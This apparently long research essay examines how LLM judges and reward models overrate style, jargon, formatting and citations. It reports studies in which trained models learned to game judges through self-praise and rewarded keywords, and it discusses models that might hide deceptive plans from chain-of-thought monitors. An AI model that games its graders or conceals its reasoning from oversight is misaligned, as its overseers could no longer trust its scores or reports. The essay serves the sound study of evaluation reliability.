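Suppose every answer has some amount of substance, S, and style, T. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are independent, so an answer's style doesn't help predict its substance. One judge scores S alone, and another scores S + T.

The highest of 100 random draws from this bell curve averages 2.51, so if the first judge picks the best of 100 answers, the winner will be about 2.51 standard deviations above average in substance. The second judge's scores have a standard deviation of √2, so its winning score averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Substance and style contribute equally to that score, so the winner is only about 1.77 standard deviations above average in each.

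The judge of substance could have reached 1.77 by choosing from 16 answers, while the other judge would need about 3,000 to reach 2.51.

More generally, if a judge gives style a weight of w and the correlation between substance and style is ρ, the winner's average substance is

2.51 × (1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

| Weight on style | Polished answers tend to be better (ρ = 0.5) | No relation (ρ = 0) | Polished answers tend to be worse (ρ = −0.5) |
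|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 2.24 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.12 | 0 |

A judge model's preference for style does little harm when careful writers are also careful thinkers, but much more when polish hides weak content. In the worst case in the table, the judge does no better than a random pick.

The same bias toward style can make a benchmark rank the wrong model first. Suppose model A's answers average 0.3 points more for substance, and model B's average 0.5 points more for style. A judge that adds the two scores gives B a lead of 0.2. Answers vary so much that B wins only 54% of the time on any one question, but over 1,000 questions B has a more than 99.9% chance of the higher average. A larger benchmark therefore makes the wrong ranking more likely, just as a larger panel is more likely to pass an impressive fabricated paper.

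### Why training is worse than picking

A judge that only selects answers is limited to those the model already writes. If substance and style are independent, even a judge biased toward style will usually choose an answer with above-average substance. But when the model is trained on the judge's choices, its answers resemble the previous winners more closely after each round, and the next round starts from the changed model.

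Substance is hard to improve because the model has to know more or reason better, while improving style may take only a few new phrases. In a hypothetical example, a model can gain at most 1 point of substance but any amount of style. After it gains that point, only style can raise its score. If each point of style then displaces 0.2 points of substance, 5 points of style bring substance back to where it began, although the total score is 5 points higher. Further training on that score leaves the model with less substance than it had at the start.

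*RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that optimizing against a learned reward model helps only up to a point, after which quality falls, as measured by a more trusted reward model. Heilig's account of GPT-5's literary nonsense, if correct, would be another example of this problem.

In an ordinary training run, nobody can tell how much of a judge's score reflects quality and how much reflects bias, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an LLM judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. In six of eight runs, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus leveled off or fell.

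Training raised the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 47.4 without any bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM judge, a self-praising model from another run nevertheless scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the normally trained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores for some of the same features. If so, damage done by training may not show up in a benchmark score.

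The model learned to exploit a rewarded feature sooner if that feature already tended to accompany good answers. In the runs on following instructions, it began exploiting the rewarded words at around step 116 but took until step 478 to exploit self-praise. Six runs are not much evidence for a pattern, and the bonus was large. Still, the pattern is a concern for pseudo-profound text, because expert vocabulary often accompanies good answers, so a model could learn to exploit it early.

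In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same problem without adding a bias. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric, or list of criteria. An LLM judge decided which criteria an answer met. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the criteria for which an answer had newly received credit. When GPT-4o mini was the judge in the medical runs, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

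### Whether real judges have this taste

Reward models often reward jargon and vagueness, the two main ingredients of pseudo-profound text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. In one case, a plain remark about exercise and healthy blood pressure became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people and four reward models compared the versions of each answer.

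For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in more than half of the cases, which is worse than chance. Three LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also favored vague answers more than people did.

The preference for jargon may come from a slight bias in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learns to treat jargon as a sign of quality can turn this small difference into a strong preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training examples in which the exaggerated version is the rejected answer. Average disagreement with people across the five features they tested fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

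By 2024, researchers had identified references and formatting as weak points of LLM judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes tests that added book citations, web references or quotations from famous people to answers, to see whether apparent authority would sway the judge. Other work from that year found that models favored answers formatted as lists.

The problem with formatting has persisted. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. Four strongly preferred markdown. In a smaller sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth model, GPT-4o, was close to the human figure.

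Results for length are less consistent. Soumik found that Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no preference for length in any of 21 models.

References also still have some influence on LLM judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that judges favor answers with diverse citations more strongly than people do, although the judges in that study could not look up the cited works. Supplying the source does not fully solve the problem, since *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a finding that judges accept claims the cited passage does not support. Labels can also bias judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favored answers labeled as written by experts and rarely mentioned the label in their explanations,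 so reading the explanations would not reveal the bias.

### The traits that predict a judge's choice

Content seems to affect judges' choices more than style does when they compare ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in both. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer and separately judged which one had more of each of 87 traits, such as clarity or technicality. The researchers then fitted a weight for each trait to predict the model's overall choices.

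The table shows the average size of some of these weights, on a scale where 1 is the average for all 87 traits. It also shows how often two judges agreed about a trait when they disagreed about which answer was better.

| Trait | Size of weight | Agreement between judges with different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 | 91.5% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.94 | 66.0% |
| Quality of the strategy | 2.96 | 68.4% |
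| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 64.2% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 92.5% |
| Technicality | 0.51 | 93.3% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 84.5% |

Formatting and technicality have little weight of their own. This is compatible with Soumik's result, because formatting can decide between two answers with the same content but matter little when the content differs. Best-of-n selection often compares answers with similar content, so formatting could matter more there than these weights suggest.

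However, the weights describe correctness as the judge perceives it. If technical vocabulary makes an answer seem more correct to a judge, the fitted model will attribute that judge's choice to correctness. The second column of figures shows that this could happen. Judges who chose different winners nearly always agreed about which answer was more technical, but they agreed about which was more correct only 66% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The 66% covers only the cases, about a tenth of the total, in which both judges kept the same verdict after the researchers swapped the order.

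Cao and colleagues did not test whether changing an answer's style, while keeping its content, changes the judge's assessment of its correctness. Researchers would need such a test to find out whether style affects perceived correctness.

### A Polish law exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM judge with professional examiners. It uses the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Three models each wrote a legal judgment on a case that the research team had not seen in advance. The official examiners marked the judgments, and then GPT-4o marked them with access to the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

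| Author of the judgment | Use of the law, out of 30 (examiners / GPT-4o) | Language, out of 10 (examiners / GPT-4o) | Total, out of 100 (examiners / GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o scored all three texts well above the pass mark of 50, but the examiners failed them all. GPT-4.1's text looked so much like a real ruling that the examiners initially thought it was legally valid. On a closer reading, they found that it relied on irrelevant case law and had "invented a problem not present in the case". Claude's text cited articles of law that do not exist.

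Karp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o gave more weight to surface features than to legal merit. That may explain its marks for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but not for Bielik, which wrote a bare outline with no legal terminology. The examiners called Bielik's reasoning unintelligible, yet GPT-4o gave it 85 points in total and the same mark for language as the other two. GPT-4o evidently failed to detect poor writing as well as poor legal reasoning.

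GPT-4o marked the three models too high, by 51, 60 and 77 points, and distinguished poorly between them. Subtracting the average excess of 63 would correctly give all three failing marks, but their totals would still be within 5 points of each other, whereas the examiners' totals spanned 29. A benchmark that used GPT-4o as its judge would put Claude first and rate Bielik almost as good.

Three texts and one judge from 2024 are too little evidence to say how well current models would mark the exam. The report of the examiners' comments also contradicts itself by criticizing Claude for naming a panel of one member instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several members when the case required one.

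### Students' mathematics

A judge can also make serious errors that have little to do with style. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 solutions that high-school students had written in real mathematics exams, and 224 solutions to the same problems by models imitating students. The four judges received a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The table shows how often their marks differed from an expert's by at least two points.

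| Judge | Solutions by students | Solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions, none of the marks differed from the first expert's by that much, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

Students write less tidily than models do, which might have confused the judges. To test this, Mao and colleagues took 72 solutions that the judge had mismarked by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard style, keeping the reasoning. The judge's marks were still at least two points off for 88.9% of them. Some of the small improvement may be due to chance, because the researchers had selected the judge's worst errors, and marking the unchanged solutions again would probably have corrected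 a few.

This is good evidence that untidy presentation did not cause most of these errors. But the researchers never made a weak solution look more impressive to see whether its mark would rise, so the result doesn't show that judges are unaffected by impressive presentation.

In a review of 64 large errors by Gemini 3 Pro, 41% concerned how heavily to penalize a mistake, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 31%, it was too forgiving of gaps in the logic. A judge that fills gaps in a student's proof could also fill them in an empty sentence that sounds deep, and removing the impressive wording would not stop it from filling gaps.

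### Reference answers and rubrics

The Polish judge and the mathematics judges all had a correct solution and marking criteria, so even the two together are not sufficient. A reference solution works best when the answer is short, such as a number. A long argument is harder to check against one, because it can be correct without resembling the reference, or wrong even though it uses all the same terms.

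A rubric divides a vague question about quality into smaller questions, but a judge can get those wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe how the judges in their training runs wrongly gave credit, then grouped the 53,447 cases. In about 21%, the answer merely touched on the right topic, and in about 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made. In many others, the answer met only part of a criterion.

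Even an accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, models grading with the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, but models grading without the rubric preferred the original's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including certain content, which encourages a model to make more claims, whether or not the extra ones are true.

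Two other methods change how the judge uses what it detects. Ji and colleagues trained a detector to warn the judge about style. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's judgments about the 87 traits but learned new weights for them from reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. But many of the labels record people's preferences rather than correctness, and new weights can't help a judge that is wrong about which answer is correct.

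### Mixed panels

Shared errors limit panels of LLM judges just as they limit panels of model reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using a different model family or prompt style does not remove the shared errors. Reward models trained on the same data also share errors that combining them does not correct, according to *CARE* (2026).

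In the selection example, adding judges helps only up to a limit. Suppose each judge scores S + T plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single judge choosing from 100 answers picks one that is 1.45 above average in substance. A panel of nine reaches 1.73, but no panel can exceed 1.77, the result without any noise.

A panel of models can cancel a bias only if some of its members have the opposite bias. Among Soumik's judges, Claude's slight preference for short answers would offset part of Llama's preference for long ones. But four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown and the fifth slightly preferred it, so a panel of all five would too. Converting every answer to plain text before judging would be cheaper than using a panel and more effective against this bias.

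### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can replace the judge. It is a program that checks a proof, written in a formal language, against fixed rules of logic. Style doesn't affect the result, so a model trained on these results can't gain anything by sounding impressive. This check is also stricter than comparing final answers or running test suites, which Mahmoud and colleagues mention for mathematics and code. Faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer, and a program can pass every test and still contain a bug, but a formal proof has to be valid at every step.

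The proof assistant checks the proof only against the formal statement it receives. If a model also writes that statement, the model may prove something easier than the theorem it describes in words. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the theorem, though the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

Allan Brooks's theory would probably have failed before the checking began, because nobody could translate it into Lean without deciding what its terms meant. Stephen Hsu's physics paper is a harder case. A proof assistant could have checked the derivation of his condition, but Oppenheim's main objection was that the condition tests for the wrong thing. A proof assistant can't check whether a formula captures a physical principle, because it takes the formula as given.

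## Judging arguments about AI alignment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of this work can go wrong in the way Oppenheim described in Hsu's physics paper, where a correct derivation could still test the wrong thing. For instance, a team may want to know whether a training method that works on today's models would also work on far more capable ones. No proof assistant can answer this, and running the experiment could be dangerous, so the team has to judge arguments.

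A leading plan for aligning very capable AI is to have models do more and more of the research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if no model tries to sabotage the work, because mistakes that nobody catches would be enough.

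### Why alignment research is exposed

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. They check some work mainly by watching whether a number improves, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. They can check ordinary science with experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, allows neither, so people can only think and argue about it, and no result at the end shows who was right.

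Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how it can be checked, not on the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because other physicists could test its predictions.

Alignment research includes both ordinary science and conceptual research. Training a model on insecure code and then measuring how often it misbehaves is ordinary science. Working out how a future model might go wrong, or deciding whether test results show that a model is safe enough to release, is conceptual research. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because they disagree about it widely and persistently.

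Mistakes about alignment may also do more harm. If a model gives bad advice about making AI more capable, the training run fails and the company tries again. If it misses a flaw in the argument that a system is safe, the company may release the system and have no chance to fix the mistake.

Even experiments depend on conceptual judgments. Researchers can't put a very capable AI in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they measure a substitute, such as its honesty in tests. Bowkis and colleagues list choosing the substitute among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

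A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that ordinary science also relies on conceptual judgment. The reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signaling chemicals, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. The reader attributed the difference to an unstated and false assumption about what one of the experiments measured.

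Carlsmith replied that people could test that explanation once somebody had thought of it. The reader answered that this works only when a model raises an objection. A researcher can usually check whether a gap that the model points out in a paper is real, but can't check that nothing is missing when the model reports that the paper looks good. The reader had already run into this problem with sycophantic models, which failed to mention serious confusions in ideas the reader showed them.

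I find no reply in that exchange that removes the asymmetry, but it also applies to human colleagues.

 

### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

To find out how well models judge such arguments, researchers need a standard to compare the models' judgments with. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people can often agree about an argument while disagreeing about the conclusion. For example, nobody knows whether utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone, is correct. But if its defender has limited the theory to finite cases, both sides can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant.

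Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), therefore consists of positions, critiques of those positions, and expert ratings of the critiques. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. The 2025 version had 951 rated critiques, about half of them written by models. By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings.

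The experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
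| Overall | How good the critique is as a whole |

A critique's centrality multiplied by its strength gives the share of the position that it refutes. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and a reader who had been certain of the position should now be 75% sure of it.

Two of the ratings, clarity and dead weight, apply directly to pseudo-profound text. Clarity is close to Cohen's idea of the unclarifiable, since a dense proof can get full marks but a critique whose meaning nobody can work out gets 0. The rubric's definition of dead weight includes content that seems to say something but conveys nothing, "sometimes called 'BS'". Its example is the complaint that a position ignores the "nuanced complexities" of an issue, with no mention of which ones or why they matter. Appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength.

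The experts agree with each other more than models agree with them. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, their ratings differed by 0.139 on a weighted average of the scales, while GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.208. GPT-5 was the best model at the time. Up to six people also rated 52 critiques independently, then discussed them for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. The raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right.

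But these raters work in the same small field, and Cooper rated almost every critique. Some of their agreement may come from a shared outlook, so a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to solve an old problem in ethics, which is that statements about how things are don't seem to imply anything about how they ought to be. The argument runs as follows:

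1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first two statements appear to be plain facts, yet a moral conclusion follows from them. One critique is that statement 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts and Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's best models in 2025, rated this critique.

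| Rating | Experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The experts are right about its strength. Statement 1 only reports a belief, and anyone can accept that Aunt Dahlia holds it without an opinion on whom Bertie should marry. Statement 2 introduces the "ought", because anyone who accepts it has to accept all of her moral opinions. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and all three experts gave that critique full marks for strength.

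The correctness ratings are more debatable. On the rubric, 0 means that every statement in the critique is false, but this critique correctly concedes that the argument is logically valid. Cooper and colleagues admit that raters often estimated correctness by eye, which could explain a small part of the gap, but not a score of 1.0.

Claude noted that statement 1 "describes what someone believes", which is the fact that defeats the critique. It still argued that the statement "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Smuggling a value judgment into a factual premise is a common mistake, and the critique looks like a standard objection to it. Claude seems to have recognized the type of objection without checking whether it applied.

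The critique's meaning is clear, so it isn't pseudo-profound. But a judge that accepts an objection because its form is familiar would also be likely to overrate text that uses familiar words.

Claude and the experts agree that the argument fails, but Claude puts the flaw in the wrong statement. Someone relying on its critique to repair the argument would rewrite statement 1 and leave the real flaw in statement 2. Researchers often use critiques to repair arguments and plans, including plans for making AI safe.

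This was one of Claude Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. They found that adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

### Ranking critiques and scoring them

LMCA can measure discernment separately from the overall level of a model's scores. To measure discernment, the researchers compare pairs of critiques of the same position. If the expert gives critiques i and j the ratings rᵢ > rⱼ, the model's error on that pair is

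- 0 if it also rates i higher,
- (rᵢ − rⱼ)/2 if it rates them equally,
- rᵢ − rⱼ if it rates j higher.

Rating every critique 0.3 too high would not change a model's ranking error. The researchers also measure the distance between a model's ratings and the expert's, which this bias would increase.

| Model | Ranking error | Distance from the expert's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
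| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.143 | 0.318 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | – |

Random ratings get half of the comparisons wrong on average, so GPT-5's error of 0.080 means it got about 23% wrong, with larger differences weighted more heavily. GPT-4.1 nano did no better than chance.

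The newer Gemini model probably ranks critiques better than the older one, but its ratings are further from the expert's. A researcher should therefore prefer the newer model for picking the best of ten critiques and the older one for judging whether a single critique is any good.

Only a few of the leading models in 2025 had a smaller squared error on the overall rating than a program that gave every critique the dataset's average, a little over 0.3. This is less damning than it sounds, because squared error heavily penalizes extreme ratings, and a model can score badly by expecting the average critique to be better than it is. Cooper and colleagues did not want to measure that expectation, and it does not affect the ranking error, but they are not yet sure which measure is best.

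They also compared ten pairs of results from models with and without a "thinking" mode, which lets a model reason at length before it replies. Thinking reduced the ranking error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average change was about 0.001, and most changes were well within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

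The models without this mode could still write out their reasoning, as Claude Opus 4 did about Aunt Dahlia, so the comparison shows only that extra reasoning didn't help. A small test from 2026 suggests that some reasoning helps somewhat. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it gave only a number and 0.050 when it reasoned first.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

That test comes from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026), which trained the open model Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA's ratings. The model had to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. Its final rating was the average of the digits weighted by the probability pₖ it gave to each digit k, or Σ k·pₖ, so the result did not vary from run to run.

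Training only on this average would have allowed a strange solution. If the expert's rating corresponded to 4.5, the model could match it by giving equal probability to 0 and 9, which would express no opinion that anybody holds. The researchers therefore trained the model towards a bell curve centered on the expert's rating r, in which the target for digit k is proportional to

exp(−(k − r)² / (2σ²))

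where σ sets the width of the curve. A near miss then costs much less than a wild one, which makes sense because the experts' ratings are themselves uncertain.

Before training, the model greatly overrated worthless critiques, defined as those with an expert rating of 0.1 or less. The results below come from one set of critiques kept out of training, with the model's ratings converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

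| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model was three times as likely to give top marks to a worthless critique if a model rather than a person had written it. The difference, about 17 cases against 4, is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The fluency and confidence of model-written text may have raised the ratings. But worthless critiques by people also averaged 0.62, so a preference for machine prose does not explain most of the overrating.

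The way critiques were selected for the dataset may also have widened the gap. Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques with models, had their best LLM judges rate them, and kept those that the judges disagreed on or rated highly, including some rated highly by mistake. This selection, which wasn't applied to the human critiques, made worthless critiques that fool LLM judges more likely to enter the dataset.

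Moderate selection would be enough to produce the whole gap. Suppose the untrained model would give top marks to 10% of all worthless critiques, whoever wrote them. If model-written critiques in that 10% were 3.7 times as likely as the rest to enter the dataset, they would make up 29% of the worthless model-written critiques there. The study describes the selection as fairly weak, because nobody chose critiques for being overrated by this particular Qwen model. But LLM judges share many errors, so Qwen would tend to overrate the same critiques as the other judges.

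Training reduced the ranking error in all five of the ways the researchers split the critiques between training and testing, and on average it closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that the model's judgment improved, which the drop to 0% doesn't show by itself. Most critiques in the dataset are poor, so a model could produce that drop by learning to give low marks to everything, but this would leave the ranking error unchanged.

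The trained model could still have done well by recognizing who wrote a critique instead of judging its quality. In LMCA, model-written critiques are mostly weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. To test for this, the researchers reworded the critiques. The trained model's ratings hardly changed, and it kept its advantage over the original model.

This shows that the model hadn't merely memorized phrases from its training data, but it could still have relied on cues that survive rewording, such as a critique's length, the order of its points or a tendency to make generic objections. A harder test would have people rewrite the weak model-written critiques and models rewrite the strong human-written ones, so that the style would point to the wrong answer.

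Translation into Mandarin removes the original wording. In two of the five divisions, the trained model did worse than the original model on the translations. The researchers think this may be partly because they stopped the training early. On one of the other three divisions, they went through the training data 12 times instead of three, which greatly improved the results in both languages.

| Test | Before training | 3 passes | 12 passes |
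|---|---|---|---|
| English, ranking error | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin, ranking error | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The model reached these results with only 262 critiques in its training data, so it probably had much of the ability before it was trained on them. Similarly, GPT-4 was much better at separating quotations from nonsense when its prompt included instructions on what to look for.

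The study proposes using such judges as reward models to train other models to argue well, but predicts that those models will find ways to exploit the judge. One obvious way would be to use the cues that remain after rewording.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests to track progress across models. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other two tests make up 20% each.

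ACCoRD measures whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a researcher asks a model for the probability of A, and asks a separate copy for the probability that both A and B are true. The second probability should never be higher than the first. The index uses 567 such checks. A model can pass them and still have false beliefs, but if it fails one, at least one of its answers is wrong. DTBench consists of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations in which someone can predict a model's behavior or a model deals with copies of itself.

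Claude Opus 5 was the best model in August 2026, scoring 73.6 (plus or minus 2.1) on a scale where random guessing scores 0. The researchers estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91 instead of 100, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of leveling off. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after these results, so today's best models would probably score higher.

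Scores differ widely between the tests that make up the total. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly. If Opus 5 did about as well, its average on the other two tests was only about 68, while the ceiling would be 89. The researchers loosely predict that models will start to approach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027.

A model with a high LMCA score may also rate arguments too highly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Adding the same amount to all of a model's ratings doesn't change the correlation, so a model could score well and still rate every researcher's argument as excellent.

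### How a bad judgment spreads

One bad judgment can affect a whole research project. In a hypothetical example, a company wants to know whether its new model secretly plans to deceive people, and its researchers use other models at every step.

An LLM judge chooses among a hundred possible studies. It picks one that searches a model's chains of thought for deceptive plans, and passes over one that tests whether the model can plan without writing anything down.

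Some evidence suggests that models are weak at this step. On Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, even the best model agreed with safety researchers less often than other researchers would be expected to. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

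Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, report nearly the opposite. They gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that research but were much worse at matching its concrete approaches. The two results may not conflict, because *IdeaTaste* measures whether models propose what researchers went on to do, and a model can pick a popular topic without finding a good question.

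The company will eventually find out whether the study it chose worked, but it will never learn what the other 99 would have found.

The chosen study depends on the assumption that a model has to write out any complicated plan. The researchers ask an LLM for critiques, and one is that the model being studied might plan internally and write down only harmless steps. Another is that the study neglects "the multifaceted nature of machine intention". If the LLM judge rates the second critique higher, the researchers will add a paragraph about the facets of intention and go ahead with the study, and only another argument can correct the mistake.

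The figures for the untrained Qwen model suggest how often this could happen. Suppose a model writes 100 critiques, of which 10 are sound and 90 are worthless. If the judge gives top marks to all the sound ones and to 29% of the others, 26 of the 36 critiques with top marks are worthless. Training would help a great deal, but the trained model's result of 0 out of 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, four or five worthless critiques would still get top marks.

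Next, the researchers search 10,000 chains of thought and find no deceptive plans. This step has good feedback because anyone can rerun the search and check the count. The count is correct, so checking it only makes the researchers more confident.

The report on the study could state that the model's written reasoning contained no deceptive plans, or that the model doesn't plan to deceive people. Readers can check the first claim against the data, but the second also depends on the assumption that a model planning to deceive people would write its plans down. If a model reviews the report and finds no problem, readers can't tell from its review whether it missed something.

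Another team then trains a detector on the same chains of thought, using them as examples of honest reasoning. If some of these chains of thought hid a deceptive plan, the detector learns to classify such cases as honest. It still does very well when the team tests it on more examples labeled the same way. The team will discover the mistake only if someone measures deception differently or if the deception does visible harm.

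A safety assessment usually combines many arguments. If it depends on eight of them and each has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all eight are sound is 66%.

### Choosing experiments and judging finished work

Two studies from autumn 2026 give very different impressions of how far models can be trusted with research. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), models preferred their own output to better work by people.

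*TasteVal* gives a model a fixed problem in AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding model runs it and reports the results, and the first model uses them to design the next one. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, but the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small. Each Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

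By this measure, the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a given result.

Epoch AI tested language models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the work by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models in the new test met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

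Feedback could explain most of the difference. If a model in *TasteVal* overrates its own idea, the next result shows the idea doesn't work, and the model can drop it. A model planning a project for Epoch gets no such result, so a preference for its own first attempt can last until a person grades the work.

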